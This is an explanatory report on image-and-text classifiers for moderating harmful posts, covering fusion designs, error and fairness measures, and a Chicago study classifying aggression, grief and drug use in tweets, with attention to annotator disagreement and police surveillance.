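# Image-and-text classifiers for harmful posts: accuracy, bias across communities and the limits of automated moderation

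## How a post is scored, flagged and removed, and how errors are counted

Social media platforms forbid content such as threats, graphic violence, drug sales and hate speech. People upload far more posts than human staff could read, so platforms rely on classifiers, which are programs that give a post a score for belonging to a category such as "threat". Many posts pair a picture with words, and engineers call a classifier multimodal if it takes more than one kind of input, here the image and the text. A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can form an insult together, and a caption can show that an alarming picture is an album cover.

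Enforcing a platform's rules in this way is called content moderation. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes an early system in which users reported posts and staff reviewed them one at a time. Software now scans posts as they arrive, but it sometimes flags harmless posts and misses ones that break the rules. The wrong flags may affect some communities more than others, for instance where a group's slang resembles threats. Researchers and platforms have tried to measure how often these errors happen, but readers can easily misread the figures unless they know how a post is scored and what each error measure counts.

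### From upload to decision

In an invented example, a young man posts a photograph of himself holding something shaped like a gun. His caption is "pull up", which means "come over" between friends but can be a dare to come and fight between rivals. He has added the words "video out Friday" across the bottom of the picture. A stranger could not be sure whether the object is a pistol, a toy or a prop for a music video.

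When the post reaches the platform, a neural network called an image encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers. It is trained so that pictures with similar content produce similar lists. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook engineers, describes networks that work on the whole image, on boxes around people and objects, or on single pixels. A text encoder likewise turns the caption into a list of numbers. The usual kind first learns to predict hidden words in huge amounts of ordinary text, and engineers then adjust it on a smaller set of posts labelled by people called annotators.

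The words "video out Friday" are part of the picture, so the text encoder cannot use them until another program converts them to text. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes how Facebook did this for hundreds of millions of images a day. One network draws a box around each word, and a second transcribes the word character by character. The second network needs no dictionary, which helps with web addresses and presumably with slang. The paper lists search and recommendation as uses and does not discuss moderation, but a failure at this step would affect moderation too. In this post, the classifier would get a gun shape and "pull up" without the words that suggest a music video.

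The next step, fusion, combines image and text information into one score. Say the post scores 0.72 for "threat". Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes an arrangement in which one model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses whether to delete the post, demote it (leave it up but show it lower in other people's feeds) or send it to human reviewers. The choice can depend on several thresholds, which are scores above which the platform takes a given action. Halevy and colleagues describe immediate removal where the classifier's confidence is very high, and human review, sometimes with demotion in the meantime, where it is lower. With thresholds of 0.95 for removal and 0.6 for review, the young man's post would stay online, perhaps demoted, until a reviewer got to it.

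A post could wait a while for review. Meta (2024) orders its review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to violate the rules. If reviewers find a violation, Meta removes the post and its author can appeal. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions in training, so a reviewer who misreads a phrase such as "pull up" affects more than one post.

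The company chooses the threshold, and changing it changes the errors even if the classifier stays the same. Halevy and colleagues argued that software should lean towards catching more violations and leave the final decision to people. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a move in the other direction, saying the company would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Such a change reduces wrong removals but increases missed violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to more advanced AI systems. People will still make the most consequential decisions, and users will still be able to appeal.

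### Three ways to combine picture and words

Late fusion, the simplest design, uses one classifier for images and another for text, and combines their scores at the end. *Multimodal Classification for Analysing Social Media* (2017) describes a version that multiplies the two probabilities for each category and picks the category with the highest product. If the image classifier gives the photo 0.6 for "threat" and 0.4 for "harmless", and the text classifier gives "pull up" 0.5 for each, the products are 0.30 and 0.20, so the program picks "threat". The caption "shoot starts at six" would produce the same result if the word "shoot" also brought the text score to 0.5, although most people would think the second post showed a film set. The results match because the program uses only the classifiers' scores at this stage, not the photo or caption.

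Early fusion joins the encoders' lists of numbers, called features, and trains a single classifier on the joined list. That classifier can learn that a gun shape together with "shoot starts at six" is usually harmless. Halevy and colleagues judged late fusion easier to build but ineffective where the meaning depends on a subtle combination of image and text. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) tested both on pictures with overlaid text and found that early fusion generally did better.

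Joining the lists is not enough by itself. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) tested simple versions of early and late fusion on the same memes, and both came out close to guessing. Each was scored by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hateful meme higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Early fusion reached 0.51, and two kinds of late fusion reached 0.53 and 0.56. The stronger early-fusion models of 2020 processed words and image together inside the network instead of only joining the two lists. A classifier can also learn to rely mainly on one input. Halevy and colleagues point out that posts nearly always have text and only sometimes a picture, so training can produce a model that largely ignores the picture.

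Papers define "early" and "late" fusion differently. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) counts joining features from separate encoders as late fusion, while *The Hateful Memes Challenge* calls the same design "middle" fusion. Here, as in the 2017 paper, fusion is early if the features are joined before classification and late if separate scores are combined.

The third design uses a vision-language model, a large model that takes images and text and answers in text. The platform gives it the post and the written rule and asks whether the post breaks the rule. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried this with 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models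 Bluesky's policy at different levels of detail, from a list of labels with short definitions to the full text, which includes the reasons for the rules and the exceptions to them. The full text is about 3,000 words long, compared with 26,000 for Meta's policy by the team's count. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged.

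On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the unsafe ones, and 55% of its flags were right. Bluesky's own system made no wrong flags but caught only 12%. The sample held fewer than thirty unsafe posts, so these percentages could easily change with another sample. Giving the best model ten past decisions per label instead of the detailed rules worked about as well but cost nearly three times as much. The researchers did not test whether the models' errors affect some groups of users more than others.

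A correct label also does not show that the model applied the rule. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke platform policies into 93 single rules and 92 relations between them, such as might link a ban to its exception, and tested ten models on 2,166 cases with image and text. The models were weakest at working out how the rules relate. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100 on that task, and some models built specially for safety work scored below 7. For the young man's post, this task matters most, because a ban on threats with weapons may well have an exception for artistic performance.

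A text answer has no threshold, but engineers can recover one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, did so at TikTok for videos, and the method carries over to photos. They trained a model to answer with the single word "Yes" or "No". Before it produces a word, such a model computes a raw number for every word it could produce. If Y and N are the numbers for "Yes" and "No", then

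score = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N).

When Y exceeds N by 2, the score is 0.88. The platform can set a threshold on that score, as with any other classifier.

At TikTok, a model used zero-shot, meaning it was shown no examples before judging posts, did slightly worse than a conventional multimodal classifier. It scored 31 on F1, compared with 37 for the classifier. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and both missed violations and wrong flags lower it. After training on TikTok's own data, the model scored 61.

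The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. One of the open models in the Bluesky study processed about 49 posts a minute, so a million posts would take two weeks. TikTok therefore uses a lightweight filter that compares each new video with a store of typical violations and drops 97.5% of the traffic before a more computationally demanding model handles the rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any violation the filter drops never reaches the better model. *UNIVID* (2026) describes another working system, in which a vision-language model writes a description of each video for the moderation software to use. The system cut missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful flags by 37.0% relative to the platform's previous system. Without the starting rates, readers cannot tell how many wrongful flags remain.

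### Matching banks

Platforms do much of their automatic removal with matching banks, which detect copies of banned images without a classifier. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's rulings, explains how Meta's banks work. A human reviewer picks out an image, and software converts it into a hash, a short string of data that identifies the image, and stores the hash in a bank for one particular policy. The platform then compares other images with the bank, either at upload or by checking old posts. When an image matches, the software takes the action Meta has set for that bank, which may be to delete the post, cover it with a warning, or leave it up because reviewers have already cleared the image. For its policy on dangerous organisations, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image is added.

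A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash is based on how the image looks, and it still matches after light changes such as a new file format, as *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) explains. Heavier changes, such as an added watermark, can prevent a match, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022). Companies also pool their hashes. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool*, describes a shared database of terrorist material that stores hashes instead of images.

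Hash matching is extremely accurate at recognising copies. *SoK* (2023) cites a false match rate of 3 in 100 million for the best perceptual hash, which would mean about 135 false matches a day on WhatsApp's 4.5 billion daily images. Its survey found that classifiers typically do worse, though it cautions that the best ones need further study. But a correct match can still lead to a wrongful removal. If a reviewer wrongly banks the young man's photo as a threat, the system will match copies of it just as accurately, including those in a news report or a friend's birthday greeting, because image matching doesn't take the caption into account. Meta gives the example of an image of a false health headline. A screenshot of it should match, but a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true should not.

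### Counting the errors

A classifier's decisions fall into four groups. Flagging a violating post and passing a harmless one are both correct. Missing a violating post is a false negative, and flagging a harmless one is a false positive. The main measures are ratios of these counts with different denominators.

- Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rule.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags. The rest make up the false negative rate.
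- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that do break the rule.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and the prevalence is 0.5%, so 5,000 posts break the rule and 995,000 do not. A classifier with 90% recall flags 4,500 of the 5,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,950 harmless posts. Of its 14,450 flags, 4,500 are right, which is a precision of 31%. At a false positive rate of 2%, the wrong flags double to 19,900 and precision falls to 18%. Precision can be this low even when the false positive rate is low, because harmless posts far outnumber those that break the rule.

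Precision therefore depends heavily on prevalence. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

| Prevalence | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 18% |
| 2.7% | 71% | 56% |

Real platforms fall within this range. In the Bluesky study, 2.7% of random posts were unsafe across all categories. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Halevy and colleagues define prevalence as what remains on the network after enforcement, and they prefer to count views because a violating post does more damage when more people see it. Clegg's figure for hate speech on Facebook in 2022, two in every 10,000 views, measures prevalence this way. Classifiers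 screen new uploads, where the share of violating posts must be higher than among the posts that remain after enforcement.

The Bluesky study also shows how a test set can make a model look better than it is. Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55% on random posts and 88% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged a far larger share of the harmless posts in the moderated set. Of every 1,000 moderated posts, about 837 were unsafe by the researchers' labels and 163 were harmless. With 97% recall and 88% precision, the model must have wrongly flagged about 110 of those 163, a false positive rate of roughly two thirds. The same calculation for random posts gives 1.5%. The harmless posts in the moderated set were hard cases that Bluesky's system had also got wrong, but there were too few of them to lower precision much.

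Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless when harmful posts are rare. The classifier in the worked example is 98.96% accurate, less than the 99.5% that a program would achieve by never flagging anything.

Researchers therefore tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. For the worked example it is 0.46. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. Both depend on the threshold. Borisyuk and colleagues found that F1 had a standard deviation of nearly six points across training runs with identical settings, and they switched to average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds. It is the mean of the precision values at each violating post when posts are ranked from highest score to lowest. If two of five posts are violating and they rank first and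 third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the prevalence. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore poor if half the posts break the rule but very good if one in a hundred does.

### Why fairness measures conflict

To ask whether a classifier is biased against a group is to compare one of these measures across groups, and the answer can depend on which one. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the prevalence in a group. Correct flags make up p × recall of all the group's posts. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of harmless posts, 1 − p, gives

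false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

A classifier can have the same precision for two groups and still wrongly flag harmless posts from one group about twice as often. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100,000 posts each, and 1% of posts in group A and 2% in group B break the rule. The classifier has 90% recall and 50% precision in both groups, so half of its flags are correct in each. In group A, it makes 900 correct flags and 900 wrong ones. The wrong flags fall on 99,000 harmless posts, which gives a false positive rate of 0.91%. In group B, it makes 1,800 correct flags and 1,800 wrong ones, and with 98,000 harmless posts the false positive rate is 1.84%.

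Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this formula to settle a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found much higher false positive rates for Black defendants, and the tool's maker replied that its high-risk label was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova showed that both were right. An equally reliable label had to produce unequal error rates because the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among the Black defendants in the data and 39% among the white ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related, more general result about three conditions: a given score means the same probability in each group, harmless cases have the same average score in each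 group, and positive cases do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence, and the same limits apply to human judges.

Precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the two groups here, and Chouldechova lists the options. A platform could keep precision and the false positive rate equal and let recall differ. In the example, recall in group B would have to fall from 90% to about 45%, leaving more than half of its violating posts online, and the people those posts threaten may well belong to group B. The platform could instead accept unequal false positive rates, as above. Or it could equalise both error rates and let precision differ, which a single threshold achieves if the classifier separates violating from harmless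 posts equally well in both groups. Chouldechova thought the last option preferable in at least some cases. She was writing about criminal sentences, where a wrong flag can lead to a person losing their liberty, but her reasoning also applies to moderation if the main concern is the harmless user who loses a post.

The theorems do not account for every gap in false positive rates. With equal precision and recall, a twofold difference in prevalence explains only a twofold difference in false positive rates. If group B's false positive rate were instead five times group A's at the same recall, precision would have to be about 29% in group B, compared with 50% in group A. Flags on group B would then be less reliable as well as more frequent, which the difference in prevalence could not explain.

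In practice, prevalence is a count of labels, though the discussion so far has treated it as a fact about the group. Chouldechova raises the same problem with police records. Police never identify many offenders, so the recorded outcome may differ from what people did, and by different amounts in different groups. On platforms, the outcome is an annotator's reading of a post, and annotators from inside and outside a community can read the same post differently. Changes in procedure also affect the figure. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that a rise in measured prevalence in the third quarter of 2025 came largely from changes to reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), AI tools will help measure prevalence from the next reports on.

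Relabelling posts can change a fairness finding even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose outsiders produced the 2% figure for group B, and domain experts, annotators who belong to or work in the community, then review the same posts. They judge that 1,000 of the 2,000 "violations" are lyrics, jokes or mourning, including 900 of the 1,800 posts first counted as correctly flagged. Prevalence in group B drops to 1%, the same as in group A. Only 900 of the 3,600 flags are now correct, so precision falls from 50% to 25%, and the false positive rate rises from 1.84% to 2.73%, three times the rate in group A.

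## A Chicago classifier for aggression, grief and drug use in tweets with images

In April 2014 Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old who identified herself as a gang member, died in a shooting in Chicago. Days earlier she had mourned a friend on Twitter and then promised revenge, according to WTTW's *What Social Media Posts Can Tell Us about Gang Violence* (2018). Desmond Patton, a social work researcher who studied her account, thought posts like these might warn of violence early enough for someone to prevent it. In some neighbourhoods, outreach workers who try to talk young people out of retaliating were already searching social media by hand for such signs.

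*Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) describes a first attempt to speed this up with software. The team hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to explain the slang, tone and emoji in about 800 tweets by Barnes and the people she talked to most. Social work students used these notes to label the tweets, and engineers trained a text classifier on the labels. The team noticed that grief often came before aggression, so a post about a death could matter as much to an outreach worker as an open threat.

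That system used only text. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2019) added images in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*. Their classifier scores each tweet separately for aggression, loss and substance use. They meant it for outreach workers, not for content moderation, but a platform that bans threats has the same trouble telling a threat from grief or posturing.

### The tweets and their labels

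The team started with Barnes and the 14 accounts she communicated with most, and followed their connections until it had 200 people. All lived in Chicago neighbourhoods with high rates of violence and had suggested on Twitter that they had a link to a local gang. In February 2017 the researchers downloaded their public tweets. They kept only original tweets with an image, and at most 20 per person so that the most active users would not dominate. This left 1,851 tweets from 173 people.

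Two social work students and two domain experts from violence prevention programmes labelled every tweet, and a fifth annotator stepped in when the students disagreed. "Aggression" covered insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and plans to retaliate, making it much broader than a platform's rule against threats. "Loss" covered grief, trauma and the death or imprisonment of a friend or relative. "Substance use" covered any drug except cigarettes and alcohol.

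A tweet counted as aggressive if even one annotator said so. That rule labeled 457 tweets as aggressive, while a majority vote would have labeled only 185. The gap was smaller for loss (397 and 308) and substance use (365 and 268). Blandfort and colleagues chose the lenient rule because a person would read whatever the software picked out, and a majority vote might drop important tweets. But under this rule, one annotator's misreading counts as correct in both training and testing. Students and residents did read some tweets differently, including some with pictures of raised middle fingers.

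Annotators also drew boxes around nine kinds of object in the pictures: people, money, handguns, long guns, joints, marijuana, "lean" (a drink made with codeine), hand gestures and tattoos. The computer scientists and social workers chose these categories together. The computer scientists had not understood why people in some photographs held a handgun by its extended ammunition clip until they learned that the clip is a status symbol in this community.

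### From a tweet to three scores

The classifier used two kinds of information about the text. The first was a list of features, such as which words and word pairs appear and which words are nouns or verbs. It also included ratings from a dictionary of Standard American English of how pleasant, active or easy to picture the words are. Since the dictionary lacked local slang and emoji, the software first translated them with a phrasebook built from this community's tweets. It then kept the 1,300 most useful features.

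The second kind came from two small neural networks, one working on whole words and the other on single characters. Each learned to detect informative sequences of one to five words or characters and converted a tweet into 100 numbers.

Two more networks processed the picture. Faster R-CNN, an object detector, picked out regions that might contain an object and gave each a label and a confidence score. The classifier received a count of each of the nine objects. Inception-v3, which had already been trained to recognise everyday things in a large public collection of photographs, described the picture as a whole. The team did not retrain it because 1,851 tweets were too few.

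The researchers mostly used support vector machines for the final decision. This older method represents each tweet as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates tweets with a label from those without it. It works fairly well with small data sets. The researchers used a separate machine for each label because one tweet can express both grief and aggression.

The team tried both early and late fusion, and for late fusion it trained one more machine to combine the separate scores.

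To test the classifier, the researchers divided the tweets into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They kept all of a person's tweets in the same part so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising a familiar user's friends and catchphrases.

### What combining image and text achieved

Blandfort and colleagues based their main conclusions on average precision. The table gives the mean over the five tests.

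| Input | Aggression | Loss | Substance use | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Text, early fusion | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Image, early fusion | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Image, late fusion | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Image and text, early fusion | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Image and text, late fusion | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

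The mean score rises from 0.51 for text alone to 0.60 for text and images combined, the 18% improvement given in the paper's abstract. But the combined classifier scored lower than the best image-only version on aggression (0.53 against 0.55) and substance use (0.48 against 0.51). On loss, it beat text alone by only 0.82 to 0.81. Each test part held only about 370 tweets, so differences this small mean little.

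The mean improved because the combined system could use both text, which works well for loss, and images, which work better for the other two labels. Using the early-fusion image classifier for aggression and substance use, and the text classifier for loss, would have given a mean of 0.61. The benefit of fusion here is therefore mostly convenience, since nobody has to work out in advance which input suits which label. Fusion did not clearly beat both single inputs on any label, as it should have if the classifier had learned how a picture changes the meaning of a caption. There may have been too few tweets to learn that from.

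The early-fusion classifier's flags for aggression were right 48% of the time, and it found 51% of the aggressive tweets. Over the whole data set, that means roughly 485 flags, about 250 of them on tweets that none of the four or five annotators had called aggressive, for a false positive rate of about 18%. A majority of annotators called only 185 tweets aggressive, so by that standard at most 38% of the flags could have been right.

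In everyday use, aggressive posts would probably also be rarer. They made up a quarter of these tweets, but 7% of a larger set that the same research group collected without requiring images. If 7% of tweets were aggressive and the classifier kept the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would fall to about 17%, or about five wrong flags for every right one. This estimate is rough because the two sets had different labelling rules.

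The word features with the most weight were mostly plausible. For loss they included "miss" and "free", as in wanting a friend freed from prison. For aggression the top five were the middle finger emoji, the syringe emoji, "opps" (rivals), "pipe" and "2017". A year has no obvious connection with aggression, so the classifier had probably picked up a chance pattern in the sample.

All the users were young people of colour from neighbourhoods with high rates of gun violence. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the classifier was biased against them, but it does give an idea of how often such a tool would be wrong about them.

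### Why the object detector failed on real tweets

Some of the nine objects were rare in the tweets, where annotators found only 15 long guns and 43 instances of lean. The team searched the blogging site Tumblr by keyword and added about 100 pictures for each of six objects. It trained the detector on both sources and tested it on each separately.

| Object | Number in tweets | Number on Tumblr | Average precision on tweets | Average precision on Tumblr |
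|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun | 164 | 41 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Long gun | 15 | 105 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Joint | 185 | 113 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Tattoo | 227 | 33 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Person | 1,368 | 74 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mean of all nine | | | 0.29 | 0.81 |

On the two sources combined the detector scored 0.54, which the researchers called "rather good", but on the tweets it was close to useless for several objects. Without "person", which is easy, the mean on tweets would drop from 0.29 to about 0.23. (The figure for long guns is very unstable, since it rests on 15 examples.)

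Blandfort and colleagues attribute the gap to how people compose pictures. A keyword search on Tumblr returns photographs in which the joint or gun is the main subject, whereas in the tweets it was usually a small detail in a picture of something else. A shortage of examples cannot fully explain the gap, because the tweets contained more joints, handguns and tattoos than the Tumblr pictures did, and the detector still missed them. The researchers concluded that they needed more pictures from similar Twitter users.

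They also tested how much a perfect object detector would help by giving a classifier the annotators' own labels for which of the nine objects were in each picture. With only these labels, it reached an average precision of 0.72 for substance use, compared with 0.33 at best for the same kind of classifier using detected objects. Leaving out joints lowered the score most, by 0.28. For aggression, perfect object labels gave only 0.54, about the same as the best image-only classifier. Handguns and hand gestures contributed most to that score.

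Current vision-language models presumably recognise a joint in the corner of a photograph far better than this detector could, so they should do much better on substance use. The gain for aggression would probably be small, since the classifier misclassified many tweets even with a complete and correct list of objects. Whether a picture of a gun is aggressive depends on who is in it and whom it is meant for, and annotators disagreed about aggression much more than about the other two labels.

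### What later text classifiers learned

Other studies of similar tweets analysed only the text, but in more depth. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), from the same research group, labelled 4,936 tweets from Barnes's network and collected about a million more without labels. They used the unlabelled tweets to learn word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar ways.

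The classifier scored 37.9 out of 100 on F1 for aggression with these local embeddings. It scored 27.3 with embeddings learned from 1.1 million tweets in African American English from across the country, slightly worse than the 29.3 it scored with random starting numbers. A platform that trained on African American English in general to reduce its errors might therefore still misread young people in one part of Chicago.

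Chang and colleagues then gave the classifier context from the author's tweets over the previous days and weeks and from past exchanges with the people mentioned. One tweet that appears to be about getting high is a taunt, because the name in it belongs to a dead member of a rival gang. The classifier got this tweet right only with the context. The overall gain was modest. F1 for aggression rose from 38.2 to 42.0, and about six in ten flags were still wrong.

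The group's first text classifier had seemed much better than that. In the talk *Can AI Reduce Gang Violence or Cause More Harm?*, Patton (2018) reported an F1 of 63.6 for aggression, from a test on 102 tweets. When Chang and colleagues retrained the classifier on their larger set, it scored 33.7. Part of the fall may reflect a lower share of aggressive tweets, which makes a high F1 harder to reach, but 102 tweets were too few for a reliable test.

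Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, examined how the context-aware classifier reached its decisions. They hid one word of a tweet at a time and measured how much the aggression score changed. In at least a tenth of the 419 tweets it had flagged, the classifier relied heavily on words such as "a" and "on". To confirm this, the researchers inserted one of these words into 800 tweets where it fit most naturally. Adding "a" changed the classification of about 3% of the tweets from harmless to aggressive, and adding "on" did so for about 5%.

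Zhong and colleagues then asked domain experts to highlight the words that made a tweet aggressive, and trained a new classifier to focus on them. Adding "a" now changed the classification of about half as many tweets as before, and adding "on" about two thirds as many. Macro-F1 rose only from 69.4 to 69.8, so that score alone would not have revealed the improvement. While highlighting words, the experts changed their minds about 39 of the 329 tweets labelled aggressive (12%) and judged them harmless. No one has published a similar check of the image-and-text classifier, which was trained on fewer tweets and a more lenient label.

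In *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*, Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023) looked for people who might want counselling or other help because they were close to someone who had died in gang violence. They avoided labelling anyone a gang member, since such a label could be wrong. One Twitter profile had pictures of a person with stacks of money, the word "gang" and a caption naming the Bloods, a well-known gang, but the Bloods were missing from a list of gangs in the user's apparent area, and the captions suggested that the pictures showed somebody the user missed.

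The researchers used tweets from the circles of Barnes and of Lamanta Reese, a teenager who died in 2017, as positive examples, and about 48,000 random tweets from Chicago as negative examples. Their preferred classifier found 42% of the positive tweets when trained on other tweets by the same people, 32% when tested on new people, and 20% when trained on one circle and tested on the other. Precision in the three tests was 84%, 48% and 93%, but these figures are hard to compare because the share of positive tweets differed between the tests. The precision of a fixed keyword list, which involves no training, also varied, from 8% to 3% to 17%.

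Murthy and colleagues also found that one of their classifiers relied most on words that are especially common in African American English. Their labels probably encouraged this, because every tweet from the two circles counted as positive whatever its content, so a classifier could do well just by recognising how people in those circles write. The researchers recommended further checks for this kind of bias before anyone used the tool.

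### Prevention or surveillance

According to Blandfort and colleagues, violence outreach workers in Chicago had asked for the tool, and it was meant to help them, "not to optimize any systems of surveillance". The researchers asked the Twitter users for consent and received no replies. They went ahead, but removed users whose accounts were private or became private during the study, and reworded tweets before showing them so that nobody could find them with a search. In the 2018 preprint, they withheld the data set and released only the extracted features, because police might use the tweets against the people who wrote them, but the version published in 2019 offered the tweets' ID numbers to researchers who signed an agreement on ethical use.

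These precautions protect the 173 people in the data set, but the researchers also published their code. Anyone with another set of labeled tweets could build a similar tool and give its flags to anyone. When half the flags are wrong, the harm depends heavily on who receives them. An outreach worker who gets a wrong flag may visit a grieving teenager unnecessarily, while a police officer who gets the same flag may open a file on the teenager.

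Patton himself has argued against police use. In *Recommendations to End Virtual Stop and Frisk Policing on Social Media*, Patton, Darkwa and Anguiano (2021) describe officers who befriend young people online under false names, and a New York police gang database that can include people for liking or commenting on a post. By their figures, 66% of those listed are Black, 31.7% Latinx and 1.1% white, and some are only 13. They want community members to interpret posts before police act on them.

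The research group's position on the police was less clear in its early years. Patton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they intended to give their tools to "government and community organizations". Chang and colleagues left it to violence prevention organisations to decide whether to involve the police. In his 2018 talk, Patton asked whether social media was becoming an apparatus for mass incarceration, and also proposed new tools to help law enforcement, among others, understand young people's posts. Later, New Public's *Can Machine Learning Break the Cycle of Violence?* reported that his group, SAFELab, did not work with police in any way.

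In the interview *Examining Violence and Black Grief on Social Media*, Patton (2022) said that family members he talked to wanted surveillance tools because, above all, they wanted their children to stay alive. He thought many researchers failed to understand this. But he had also come to believe that looking for threats "was the wrong thing to do", since by then it is too late for prevention, and his group had turned to grief and trauma. The classifier's results suit that change. Its early-fusion version did far better on loss than on aggression, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 73% on loss.

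Outreach workers apparently never got to use the classifier. In 2018 WTTW reported that the lab was working on an app for them, and Chang and colleagues also described a future tool. A later profile in the University of Chicago Magazine said Patton was still developing the software. SAFELab moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022. A 2024 paper from the lab, listed by the Annenberg School for Communication, again examines tweets with images by young people with gang ties, but it focuses on how they mourn.

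An investigation by The Intercept, which Black Agenda Report republished, found that police had help from another supplier, the monitoring company Dataminr, which flagged possible gang members on Twitter. The Intercept's sources did not know what officers did with the flagged posts.

Researchers have also continued to work on predicting violence. *Predicting Violent Crime with Gang Social Media Postings* (2019) looked for tweets that signal an imminent crime and compared them with daily crime increases in each city. It suggested that both police and community workers might find such tweets useful. *Words matter when gangs cyberbang* (2026) similarly uses 143,700 gang-affiliated tweets to predict the number of violent crimes. Its model draws on the text of the tweets and on features such as hashtags, retweets and follower counts, and the study also considers the weather. It presents the model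 as a way for law enforcement to anticipate crime and as a guide for community prevention. Such a forecast can be accurate even if the model is wrong about what a particular tweet means, so its accuracy would not justify treating someone as a suspect because of a tweet.

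## Who labels the posts: Chicago residents and social work students compared

The Chicago classifier learned what counts as aggression mainly from two social work students and two domain experts, who labelled the same tweets and often disagreed. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared the labels in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* to find out where and why the annotators disagreed.

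A violence prevention organisation in Chicago chose the experts. One was a Black man in his early twenties from the community, the other a Black woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for the organisation. A researcher showed them how to use the labelling software but gave them no definitions of aggression, loss or substance use, because the team wanted to learn how local people would apply the words. The experts typically finished within 48 hours.

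The students were women in their early twenties, one Black and one white, who had worked with young people of colour. They studied the history and rivalries of local gangs, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter accounts, and then labelled 100 practice tweets, and an experienced annotator checked their work. They were outsiders, but probably much better prepared than most content moderators.

### More aggression for the experts, more drugs for the students

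The table shows how many of the tweets each person gave each label.

| Label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

To compare the groups, the researchers counted a label as a group's if either member had chosen it. The groups disagreed about aggression on 19% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases at least one expert saw aggression and neither student did. The groups agreed well on loss, with a correlation of 0.84 between their labels, higher than the 0.66 between the two experts.

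The students and experts disagreed about substance use on only 6% of all tweets, but on about 25% of the 185 tweets with a visible joint. In about 95% of those disagreements, the students marked substance use and the experts did not. Because the students marked far less aggression than the experts and somewhat more substance use, the study doesn't support a simple rule that outsiders see too much threat.

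The students and experts sometimes disagreed even about aggression. Blandfort and colleagues report that the students read a raised middle finger as disrespectful, while the experts considered it neutral.

### Hand signs, and other things the students missed

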